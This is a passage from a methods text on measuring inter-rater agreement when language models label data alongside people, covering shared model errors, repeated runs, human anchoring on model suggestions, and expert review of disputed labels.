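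| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Unanimity among such models is weaker evidence than unanimity among independent raters. Kohli's nine models all gave the same label to 319 items, and that label differed from the human majority on 9.1% of them. Nine independent raters of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. Alpha among the nine models was 0.55, which counts their shared mistakes as agreement.

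Part of the correlation comes from the items, since many raters get the same hard items wrong. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree more with one another on texts that people also disagree about. But when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty for people, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation.

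Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. This comparison is weaker because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten of the 100 available labels for each item. That method rules out any dependence between people except through the item itself, but real people with similar backgrounds may share errors too.

A more serious problem is that all these figures depend on the reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, all the models that got the item right will appear to share an error. Hossain and colleagues tested this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation among their small models. Wrong labels could affect the correlation among the strong models more, because those models differ from the reference on only about 8% of items. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong, three models with that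 accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.3 even if their mistakes were independent. Some of the 0.56 could therefore come from errors in the labels.

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, found that models shared deviations from manual labels in a task closer to ordinary content analysis: deciding whether replies to YouTube videos were rational. They tested 20 combinations of model and prompt, most of which matched the manual labels on about 85% of replies. If their errors had been independent, all 20 would have matched on about 4% of replies (0.85²⁰), but they did so on about 20%. On the remaining replies, the models agreed more with one another than with the manual labels. In simulations, random variation around the models' most common answer fitted this pattern better than random variation around the manual labels.

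### When models disagree with one another

Other studies found much less agreement among models. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Two people had also independently coded each text for six features, such as whether participants danced or sang in unison. On these features, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.57 between two people and 0.23 between two models. The people tended to miss features that were present, while the models tended to report features that were absent.

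The average of 0.23 depends heavily on which models were included. The smallest, Llama 3.2, reported a feature in nearly every text, so its kappa with any other rater must be close to zero. The seven models form 21 pairs, and 11 include Llama 3.2 or the similarly small Qwen 3. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) asked models whether scientific terms had changed meaning, and reports average kappas between models of 0.40 and 0.48 in two research fields. People in that study agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the models.

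Differences in ability probably explain much of the conflict between these studies. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies, but 0.07 between a strong model and a small open one. Adding a panel of similar models to human raters can inflate alpha because the models tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of models with very unequal ability will usually lower alpha, since some of them are bad at the task and will disagree with the others.

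Low agreement between raters doesn't show that their errors are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the ten small models used as raters had an alpha of only 0.20 with one another, but they still shared enough errors to be equivalent to only 3.5 independent raters.

In *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, Karjus (2026) advises using models from different families, varying the prompts and adding occasional human checks. The evidence for the first two measures is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Changing the wording of the prompt left Kohli's effective number almost unchanged, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it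 from 2.2 to 1.9. Human checks are the most dependable of the three measures because they can reveal an error that every model shares.

### Repeated runs of one model

A model can label the same item differently on a second run, because most systems choose their output partly at random. Agreement between the runs is called self-consistency, or intra-rater reliability. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each with identical prompts and settings, then calculated alpha across each model's runs. The models decided whether a summary was consistent with its article and, in a separate task, chose the better of two conversations.

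| Model | Alpha across runs: summaries | Alpha across runs: conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the conversations. A study that runs such a model once gets one of several possible sets of labels, and a different set would have given a somewhat different human–model alpha.

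Turning off random sampling removes this variation but doesn't make the model more accurate. On the summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared each model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries. Qwen 3 averaged 79.4% in single runs, and scored 79.2% without sampling and 80.6% when they took the majority label of the three runs. The other two models showed the same pattern, with the majority label scoring 2.3 to 2.5 points above a single run.

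Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows that a model can repeat its own scores and still agree poorly with people. Nine people and two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen on 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34, and LLaMA's scores were 23 points too high on average. The average correlation between people was 0.97, so human inconsistency can't explain the models' low correlations.

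Adding Tiwari's three LLaMA runs to a panel as three raters would have almost exactly the same effect as the identical copies in the first table. High self-consistency means that another run would change little, which is useful to know, but it is no evidence that another rater would agree.

Researchers should therefore combine repeated runs into one rater before calculating alpha. They can use the majority label for categories, the median for ordered grades and the mean for numerical scores. They should choose a rule for ties in advance, or use an odd number of runs if there are only two labels. In the example with ten copies, combining the copies brings alpha back down from 0.88 to 0.75.

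Agreement should be measured on labels produced the same way as those for the full collection. If the model will label each item in the collection only once, an alpha based on the majority label from ten runs will slightly overstate how well its labels agree with people's. The right figure is then the average of the human–model alphas computed separately for each run.

The spread between runs is also worth keeping because it helps identify doubtful labels. Goodall and colleagues ran four models ten times on a larger set of ritual features. When more than 90% of the runs gave the same answer, that answer matched the expert's 81% of the time, compared with 68% when half or fewer of the runs agreed. The relationship was strongest for the better models and absent for Llama 3.2.

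### People who saw the model's labels

Many projects show raters a label suggested by the model and ask them to correct it. The raters still make the final decision, but because they all start from the model's label, their ratings are not independent of one another or of the model.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of seeing a model's labels on 410 crowd workers, each in only one condition. In the main experiment, workers assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination, with five workers per excerpt. One group saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that disclosed their AI origin, or already highlighted on the answer form.

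Without suggestions, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned were also chosen by at least three of the five workers. With suggestions, this share was 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The share chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. One theme, basing decisions on data, grew from 4 excerpts to 19 when workers saw the suggestions as plain text, so showing suggestions would also affect a study's conclusions.

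Using these assisted labels as the standard makes the model look much better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false labels, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. GPT-4 and Llama also matched each other (0.62) better than either matched unassisted people, so suggestions from one model would probably bring people's labels closer to the other model's too.

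Experts also agree more with a model when they see its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to interview transcripts, each working on one transcript with suggestions and another without. Their average kappa with the model was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript, though four experts are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, whereas Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers saved no time.

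#### Why agreement rises

In the earlier example, two people differ on 5% of 80 easy items and 30% of 20 hard ones, with an expected disagreement of 0.5. The model differs from each of them on 5% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. The table shows what happens if the people see the model's labels first and accept some of them without further thought.

| What the two people do | Human-only alpha | Human–model alpha |
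|---|---|---|
| Label without suggestions | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Each accept the suggestion on a random half of the items | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Both accept the suggestion on the 20 hard items | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last row is the most worrying, because people have most reason to defer to the model when they are unsure. For each hard item, the table records the model's judgement three times. All disagreement on those items therefore disappears, and the model appears to agree with people exactly as well as they agree with each other, even though nobody has read the items more carefully.

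In the middle row, where people copy at random, their agreement with the model rises four times as much as their agreement with each other, so human-only alpha can be a poor test for this influence. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), on detecting hate speech in combinations of text and images, reports a kappa between raters of 0.59 when they saw model-written hints and 0.57 on 500 new items without hints, and concludes that the hints had a negligible influence. The similar kappas only weakly support this, because raters could have moved well towards the model without their agreement with one another changing much. Kappa was 0.94 in both conditions after filtering, but that adds little evidence if the filter removed the disputed items. Comparing the raters' agreement with the model in the two conditions would have been a better test.

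Suggestions can also improve labels. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) reports that people who divided videos into labelled segments agreed more closely when they started from a model's suggestions. Adjusted mutual information, a chance-corrected measure of how similar two divisions are, was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without. Some of the increase may come from less arbitrary choices of where a segment begins, and some from people adopting the model's view of what it contains, but the agreement figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

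An outside standard can help separate them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people judged medical images before and after seeing a model's output. Judged by the original labels, seeing the output changed 184 wrong decisions to correct ones and 59 correct decisions to wrong ones. Judged by new labels from independent radiologists, on the 27 unambiguous images, it helped with 61 decisions and harmed 40. The net gain fell from 4.9 to 1.5 percentage points. People moved towards the model in both analyses, but the size of the improvement depended on whose labels were treated as correct.

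### Keeping the sources of agreement apart

The people whose labels enter alpha should work without seeing the model's labels or one another's. Tiwari's nine raters did so, as did Nakamura and colleagues. A project that needs the model's suggestions to save time can withhold them on a random sample of items, mixed in with the rest, and calculate human-only and human–model alpha from that sample alone. Or it can record each person's label before and after showing the suggestion, as in the study of medical images. The first label is suitable for measuring agreement, and the second can go into the final dataset.

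A model can also influence human raters less directly, by helping to write the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models they tested, to help draft their codebooks from the original articles, then checked the drafts by hand. Wording from a model might suit that model better than the human raters. However, the team reached the same main findings when they repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed codebooks of three studies, so a large effect is unlikely.

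When a panel includes several models, the report should give human–human, human–model and model–model alpha separately. In the example with ten copies, these are 0.80, 0.70 and 1.00, which shows that the mixed-panel value of 0.88 comes from the copies agreeing with each other. If trusted labels exist for some items, it also helps to report the average error correlation, because model–model alpha doesn't distinguish shared errors from shared correct answers.

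Significance tests, like the bootstrap, need to treat the item as the unit of evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared two tests on samples of 100 items with ten model ratings each. One test treated all 1,000 ratings as independent, and the other was based on the 100 items. In up to 28% of the samples, only the first test found a difference significant at the 5% level.

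## Finding the cause of a change in agreement

A change in alpha after a model joins a panel can come from the items, one of the human raters, the way the model uses the labels, or the codebook. Six checks help separate these causes. The first five use ratings the researcher already has, and the last requires new ones.

1. Recalculate human-only alpha on exactly the items that the model rated. If it stays the same, the choice of items did not cause the change.
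2. Calculate alpha for every pair of raters. This removes the effect of panel size and shows whether the unusual rater is the model or a person.
3. Compare base rates. If they match, the model does not simply give some label too often or too rarely.
4. Tabulate the model's labels against each person's, look for labels it never uses, and compare nominal with ordinal alpha. This separates scattered mistakes from trouble with particular categories.
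5. Separate the items on which people agree from those on which they differ. If the model departs from people mainly on items where they all agree, difficult items are not the explanation.
6. Revise the codebook or the prompt and rate again. If agreement does not improve, unclear instructions become a less likely cause.

### Which items and which raters

Suppose human-only alpha is 0.72 on 500 texts. The researcher runs the model on only the 300 longest, and mixed-panel alpha on those 300 is 0.62. If human-only alpha on the same 300 is 0.64, 0.08 of the fall comes from the choice of texts and only 0.02 from adding the model. Long texts could well lower agreement in this way, because Nakamura and colleagues tested six features of texts, including rare words and negation, and length was the only one that clearly predicted disagreement among people.

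The second check is to examine agreement for each pair of raters as well as the average. In the next example, three people (A, B and C) and a model label the same texts, and expected disagreement is the same for every pair.

| Pair | Model is unusual | Person C is unusual | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
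| A and model | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B and model | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C and model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Human-only alpha** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Mixed-panel alpha** | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Mixed-panel alpha is 0.65 in the first two columns, but the model lowers agreement in one and raises it in the other. In the last column alpha does not change, although the panel has split into two groups that apply the codebook differently. The researcher should ask A, B and C to explain their labels on a few disputed texts before drawing any conclusion about the model.

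Each pair should consist of two individual raters. Comparing the model with the people's majority label gives a higher figure, by 0.08 on average in Nakamura and colleagues' data, so comparing that figure with the agreement between two individuals is unfair. With only 100 items, small differences between pairs may also be due to chance, and a bootstrap of the difference will show which ones are too small to distinguish from it.

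### How the model uses the labels

In the earlier example, the model labelled 20 of 100 texts positive, while each person labelled 10 positive. The model disagreed with each person on 12 texts, and on 11 of those the model said positive and the person did not. If mismatches were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. The obvious explanation is a shifted threshold, with the model giving the label to weaker cases than people do.

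When a label is rare, random errors can produce the same one-sided mismatches as a shifted threshold. Suppose 10 of 100 texts are positive and a model gets a random 10% of all texts wrong. On average it misses one positive and adds nine false ones, so it finds 18 positives, and nine of its ten mismatches go in the same direction. To distinguish the two causes, the researcher has to read the extra positives. A shifted threshold mostly adds near misses, such as texts that one of the people also called positive, while random errors can add any negative text. A second run also helps, because errors that come from random sampling will mostly fall on different texts. But repeated errors do not show that the threshold shifted, because a model that runs without random sampling repeats all its mistakes, whether or not they form a pattern.

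With more than two labels, the researcher also needs a confusion table. It has a row for each label the person gave and a column for each label the model gave, and each cell holds the number of items that received that pair of labels. The next table summarises five confusion tables. In each, a person grades 100 texts from 1 to 5, giving each grade to 20 texts, and the model gives a different grade on 20 of the 100.

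| Cause | The 20 mismatches | Times the model gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Mismatches of two or more grades | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | One in every cell off the diagonal | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shifted threshold | Five texts from each of grades 1 to 4 move up one grade | 15, 20, 20, 20, 25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Narrowed scale | Every text with a 5 gets a 4 | 20, 20, 20, 40, 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
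| Different reading of one category | Five texts from each other grade get a 3 | 15, 15, 40, 15, 15 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Ambiguous items | Neighbouring grades, equally in both directions | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Nominal alpha is almost the same in every row, so it doesn't help find the cause. Krippendorff's ordinal distance makes random error identifiable. Random mismatches can fall anywhere on the scale, so they are as serious as chance would make them, and ordinal alpha is no higher than nominal alpha. The three rows with an ordinal alpha of 0.95 all involve neighbouring grades, and the model's base rates distinguish them. When the model reads one category differently from people, the mismatches fall in a single column of the confusion table. This could happen if people gave a 3 to average texts and the model gave it to any text with both good and bad points.

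Another useful test is to merge two categories and recalculate alpha. Krippendorff lists the gain or loss from merging among the things alpha can measure. Merging grades 4 and 5 would remove every mismatch in the narrowed-scale row, but only a quarter of those in the shifted-threshold row. Whether the merged scale is good enough for the study itself, and not just for this test, depends on whether the study needs to distinguish a 4 from a 5.

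#### A model that used three of five labels

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the Minerva-7B study described earlier, a language model rater used only three of the five labels over 50 judgements, which looks like a narrowed scale. A second person then replaced the model.

The study gives two figures for kappa between the two human raters on the five-level scale, 0.45 and 0.54, and the published data support the higher one. The raters chose the same label for 17 of 25 responses, or 68%. Chance would produce about 31% agreement, based on how often each label appears in the final ratings of those responses, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 0.54.

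The evidence for a narrowed scale is weak, however. With the five labels merged into two, kappa was higher with the model than between the two people, but with 25 responses the difference is about one response. The researchers also renamed a label between the two rounds, so the rater was not the only thing that changed. The model never used two of the labels, but that is a sign of a narrowed scale only if those labels were needed, and in the final ratings "degraded" applies to only three responses and "already correct" to none.

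### Systematic and random disagreement

Krippendorff generalized this kind of diagnosis in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008). Disagreement is systematic when it follows a pattern, as when one rater always grades higher than another, and random when it does not. Most reliability measures combine the two. Krippendorff proposed a separate measure of each to accompany alpha for nominal data, extending 1970 work on interval data. Krippendorff intended these measures to help researchers write better instructions and to alert them to two kinds of error in imperfect data.

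The two kinds of error affect a study's results differently. Suppose half the articles in each of two newspapers are opinion pieces. If a model mislabels a random 10% of the articles, both newspapers will still appear to have about 50% opinion. If the model instead labels a fifth of one newspaper's reports as opinion, it also mislabels 10% of that newspaper's articles, but the newspaper will appear to have 60% opinion. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain. Random errors can also distort results. In the rare-label example, they raised the number of positives from 10 to 18.

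In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "systematic" and "random" differently from Krippendorff. They call an error systematic if it comes from ambiguity in the task, and random if it comes from the particular person or model. A model that always grades one step too high therefore makes systematic errors in Krippendorff's sense but random errors in theirs.

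Their method is for ordered scales and starts from a set of reference labels. Two people who did not help to make those labels rate a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. An error of one grade counts as a boundary error, and an error of two or more grades counts as a conceptual error. For each type, let h be the people's error rate and m the model's. Xu and colleagues then divide the model's errors into two parts:

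task-driven error = h × m / (h + m)

model-specific error = m − task-driven error

They tried this on four educational tasks, such as grading the grammar of sentences by second-language learners. GPT-5 was more accurate than the much older GPT-3.5 on all four, but estimated task-driven error changed by less than one percentage point on each. Better prompts also left this error largely unchanged. They conclude that task-driven error limits what better prompts can achieve, and that a researcher can estimate this limit with little effort before spending time on prompts.

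The formula itself produces much of that stability. If h is 0.20 and m falls from 0.30 to 0.20, task-driven error falls only from 0.12 to 0.10, while model-specific error falls from 0.18 to 0.10. This happens whichever errors the better model avoids, because the formula uses only error rates, not which items were wrong. If people and the model each got 20% of items wrong, the formula would count half of the model's errors as task-driven, even if people and the model made errors on entirely different items. The result is therefore poor evidence that the task caused those errors.

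Separating errors by distance is the more useful part of the method, but it requires labels that have an order, and one of the four tasks was to classify a tutor's teaching moves, which have no obvious order. Xu and colleagues suggest adding examples near the boundary when most errors are one grade apart, and rewriting the definition when many are further apart. This advice fits two of their tasks. Prompts improved with 200 labelled examples helped considerably on a task where people's errors were mostly between neighbouring grades, while better prompts helped very little on a task where the errors were mostly conceptual. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow.

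### Items that divide people

The fifth check uses the individual items. If three people split on 20 of 100 texts and the model's errors are unrelated to difficulty, about a fifth of its mismatches with the majority should fall on those 20 texts. A much larger share suggests that the same texts are hard for both the model and the people. Mismatches on texts that the people rated unanimously are worth reading first, because disagreement among the people can't explain them.

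Nakamura and colleagues ran this check on their 14 tasks, each a yes-or-no question about texts drawn at random from a published study's material. Thirteen of the studies came from leading general journals. The team added the fourteenth, on whether speeches present climate change as a security threat, because they expected it to be hard for models.

Human-only alpha ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. Nakamura and colleagues split the studies at 0.4 into two groups of seven. Human–model agreement was lower in the group where people agreed less with one another. This alone does not show that models and people struggle with the same texts, because no rater can agree consistently with erratic human labels.

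They held out one person at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. The table gives raw agreement, averaged over the 13 models. The figures for people are estimates from the published agreement rates.

| Studies | Other two agree: person held out matches them | Other two agree: models match person held out | Other two differ: models match person held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reliable | about 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
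| Less reliable | about 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On clear texts, the average model was nearly as close to the held-out person as the other two people were. On divided texts, the other two people chose different labels, and with only two labels available, the held-out person must match one of them and so belongs to the majority. The 0.66 therefore means that the average model chose the majority label on about two-thirds of these texts. Part of the drop from 0.89 would appear even for a rater who made no mistakes, because a two-to-one majority is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous panel.

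Disagreement among the models is better evidence, since measuring it requires no human labels. The models disagreed more often on the texts that divided people. In the more reliable studies, two randomly chosen models would differ on 7.5% of the texts on which all three people agreed and on 25.0% of those on which the people split. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 8.5% and 23.9%.

Experts found these texts difficult too. Political scientists with doctorates and relevant expertise labelled texts on climate security (two experts) and fiscal policy (three experts). Half of the texts were those on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second.

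The study also recruited 165 crowd workers, whose ratings were noisier. On the texts the experts labelled, crowd workers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on the easy half and 66% on the hard half. Low agreement on texts that everyone else finds easy suggests inattention or lack of skill rather than ambiguity. Across all 14 studies, the crowd workers did disagree more on contested texts, but their average alpha with the three researchers was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts.

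A researcher with only one model can look for difficult texts by running it several times on each text, but this works only for some models. In ten runs, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people disagreed on and 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were only 2% and 1%, so a stable label from it is little evidence that a text is clear.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their human benchmark came from untrained coders, so the study compares models with people given the same written instructions, not with trained experts. They also note that fewer than 14% of labels were positive in four of the studies, which made alpha low and unstable. In the task of identifying commercial issues in interviews with diplomats, changing a single rating could raise alpha from about 0.37 to 0.43.

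In the three studies where the original researchers had labelled the same concept by hand, the coders disagreed with the original labels no more than with one another. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the three coders being unusual.

### Revising the codebook or the prompt

When people disagree about a text, the text may be ambiguous or the codebook may not cover it. Revising the instructions helps to distinguish these cases and is established practice with human raters. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter, describes a cycle in which a second person rates the material, the researcher inspects the disagreements and revises the scheme, and they repeat this until agreement is adequate. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, also lists ambiguous or inappropriate instructions as a source of problems.

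When a model is one of the raters, it is best to change the prompt and the codebook separately. If the human raters followed a rule that the prompt left out, the researcher can add the rule to the prompt and rerun only the model. A rise in human–model alpha then suggests that the model lacked information. If the codebook is unclear, all the raters have to rate again after the researcher revises it, and human-only alpha shows whether the revision helped.

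Nakamura and colleagues tested a revised codebook on one task, deciding whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Human-only alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B, the oldest of the 13 models, and Qwen2.5-7B agreed less with people, perhaps because weaker models have trouble applying longer instructions. If a panel included one of these two models, the revision would raise agreement between people but lower their agreement with the model, and alpha for the whole panel would combine the two effects.

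It is less clear which part of the revision helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe the revision as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the original and revised versions printed in their appendix have nearly the same definitions and rules, and the main difference is four sample passages, two political and two military. If the printed versions are the ones they used, the sample passages may account for most of the improvement.

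The same three people also rated the same 100 texts twice, so practice or memory could explain some of the improvement. The crowd workers provide a partial check, because each was randomly assigned to a single task and saw only one version of the codebook. On the 20 texts they rated, two workers were 13 percentage points less likely to differ with the revised version, which practice can't explain. Their agreement with the three researchers rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. A researcher who revises a codebook should measure the improvement on new items, since rules written to settle particular disputes will work best on the texts that prompted them.

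The rules for assigning labels are the best part of the prompt to check first. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven models with 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or leaving out six components. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, telling the model what role to play added about 1, and asking it to reason step by step added less than 1. Most of the models were also more sensitive to these changes on texts that people disagreed about, so a label that changes with minor rewording is another sign of a difficult text.

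Some texts will remain ambiguous after every reasonable revision. A rule such as "label all unclear texts negative" would raise alpha but also hide the problem and bias the results. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the study's result twice, once with all the ambiguous texts labeled negative and once with all of them labeled positive. If 100 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 300 of the other 900 are positive, the share of positive texts lies between 30% and 40%. To avoid reviewing every text by hand, they estimate which texts are ambiguous from disagreement among several models, then correct that estimate with a random sample checked by people. The range is valid only if the remaining texts are labeled correctly. Missing some ambiguous texts would make it too narrow, so they advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever a second label is defensible.

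## Whether a drop in agreement shows that the model is wrong

Suppose a researcher has ruled out the other causes of a fall in alpha. The people and the model rated the same items from the same codebook, their base rates match, and the model still agrees with people less than people agree with one another. Concluding that the model is a bad rater takes four more premises:

1. Each item has one right label.
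2. People give that label more often than not.
3. Raters make their mistakes independently, so one rater's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely.
4. A rater less accurate than these people is too inaccurate for the study.

Whether the last premise holds depends on the purpose of the labels. Adding a model that is right 90% of the time to a group of experts who are right 97% of the time will lower alpha, but the model may still be good enough for a rough count of topics in a million articles. Invented cases in which the right labels are known show what happens when one of the other premises fails.

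### Cases with a known truth

In these cases three people rate items with two equally common labels, and mistakes are equally likely in both directions, so D_e is 0.5. If two independent raters are right with probabilities p and q, they differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Putting that into the formula for alpha gives

alpha for the pair = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

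Three people who are each right 80% of the time have an alpha of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A model that is right 95% of the time has an alpha of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 with each of them. A panel of all four has three human-human pairs and three human-model pairs, so its alpha is the average of the two values, 0.45. A model that is right only 70% of the time would lower alpha to 0.30.

The inference is therefore sound when all four raters err independently. If the people are equally accurate, alpha falls exactly when the model is less accurate than they are. If they differ in accuracy, a fall still means the model is less accurate than their average. The second premise matters too, because people who are right only 20% of the time also have an alpha of 0.36, and adding a model that is right 95% of the time would lower it to −0.09.

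Shared mistakes change the result completely. The table adds four cases in which people make some of the same mistakes on 100 items.

| Mistakes | People right | Model right | Human-only alpha | Mixed-panel alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 95% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| All independent | 80% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| People make the same 15 mistakes, the model none | 85% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
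| People and the model make the same 15 mistakes | 85% | 85% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| People share 5 mistakes and each gets 5% of the other items wrong, the model makes none | 90% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| The same people, and the model makes only the 5 shared mistakes | 90% | 95% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

In the third row, adding a model that is always right lowers alpha from 1.00 to 0.85, while in the fourth, adding a model that copies the people's mistakes leaves it at 1.00. The last two rows are more realistic, but alpha still falls slightly when the added model makes no mistakes and rises when the model repeats the people's five shared mistakes.

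It doesn't take many shared mistakes to produce this reversal. Let s be the share of items on which all the people make the same mistake, and e each person's independent error rate on the rest. People differ from one another on (1 − s) × 2e(1 − e) of the items, and a perfect model differs from each person on s + (1 − s)e. The perfect model lowers alpha if

s / (1 − s) > e(1 − 2e)

If e is 5%, this happens once people share mistakes on a little over 4% of the items. The right-hand side is at most 1/8, so a perfect model always lowers alpha if people share mistakes on more than 1/9 of the items.

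The inference can still hold when people share some mistakes. Mistakes that the model also makes cancel out, so the comparison depends on the remaining items. But the inference fails if people share many more mistakes with one another than with the model.

Human raters can share a mistake. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, point out that raters can agree with one another but all read the guidelines differently from the person who wrote them. People with similar backgrounds may also overlook the same problem. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, cite estimates that about 6% of the labels are wrong in two widely used datasets, 24% in a third and perhaps 30% in a fourth. Not all of these errors are shared,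 but if a majority vote decided a yes-or-no label, a wrong label means that most of the raters made the same mistake.

### When experts settle the disagreements

Mixed-panel alpha can't show which of these cases applies to a study, because it contains no information about which labels are correct. That information has to come from outside the panel, usually from experts who review the items on which people and the model disagree.

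In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this for four datasets of texts labeled for consistency with their sources. They took 160 items from each dataset and combined the answers of four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, into one label per item. Two of the researchers then judged every item on which this label differed from the dataset's own. They saw neither label, and they worked separately before discussing the items on which they disagreed. The third column below is the published error rate divided by the published disagreement rate.

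| Dataset and task | Items on which models and dataset differ | Models right on these | More accurate on all 160 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM, summaries | 39% | 43% | Dataset, by 6 points |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34% | 62% | Models, by 8 points |
| VitaminC, fact checking | 18% | 46% | Dataset, by 1 point |
| PAWS, paraphrases | 23% | 28% | Dataset, by 10 points |

The last column can be calculated without reviewing the items on which the models and the dataset agree. With two labels, both are right or both are wrong on those items, so the items can't make one more accurate than the other. Across the four datasets, the models were right in about 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%. These counts are approximate because the experts reviewed 222 items, more than the published rates imply. Each dataset has only 28 to 63 disagreements, so only the gap on PAWS is clearly larger than chance would produce.

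So a researcher who counted every mismatch as the model's mistake would have been wrong nearly half the time. The models were more accurate than they had appeared, though the original labels were still slightly more accurate overall. GPT-4's accuracy, for instance, was 0.73 when measured against the original labels and 0.83 against the corrected ones.

Part of that rise comes from the design. The experts changed a label only if the combined models had disputed it, so the corrections could raise the combined models' accuracy but never lower it. Mistakes that the models and the dataset shared went uncorrected. Braylan and colleagues describe a common safeguard, which is to also check a sample of the labels that the models agreed with.

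Nahum and colleagues also report a result that resembles the case of the model that copies people's mistakes. They trained DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, on the datasets' original labels. It ranked second of nine models when scored against those labels and eighth when scored against the corrected ones. It had probably learned some of the errors in the original labels, although the corrections also favoured models similar to the ones that had flagged the errors.

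The models' confidence helped to identify the bad labels. When the combined models were more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the dataset, they were right over two-thirds of the time. The experts found the items hard too, and agreed on only 76% of them before discussion. About 69% of the changes they then made were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had found a discrepancy that the other had missed. Several people could easily make the same mistake by all missing a discrepancy like this.

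#### Other reviews of disputed labels

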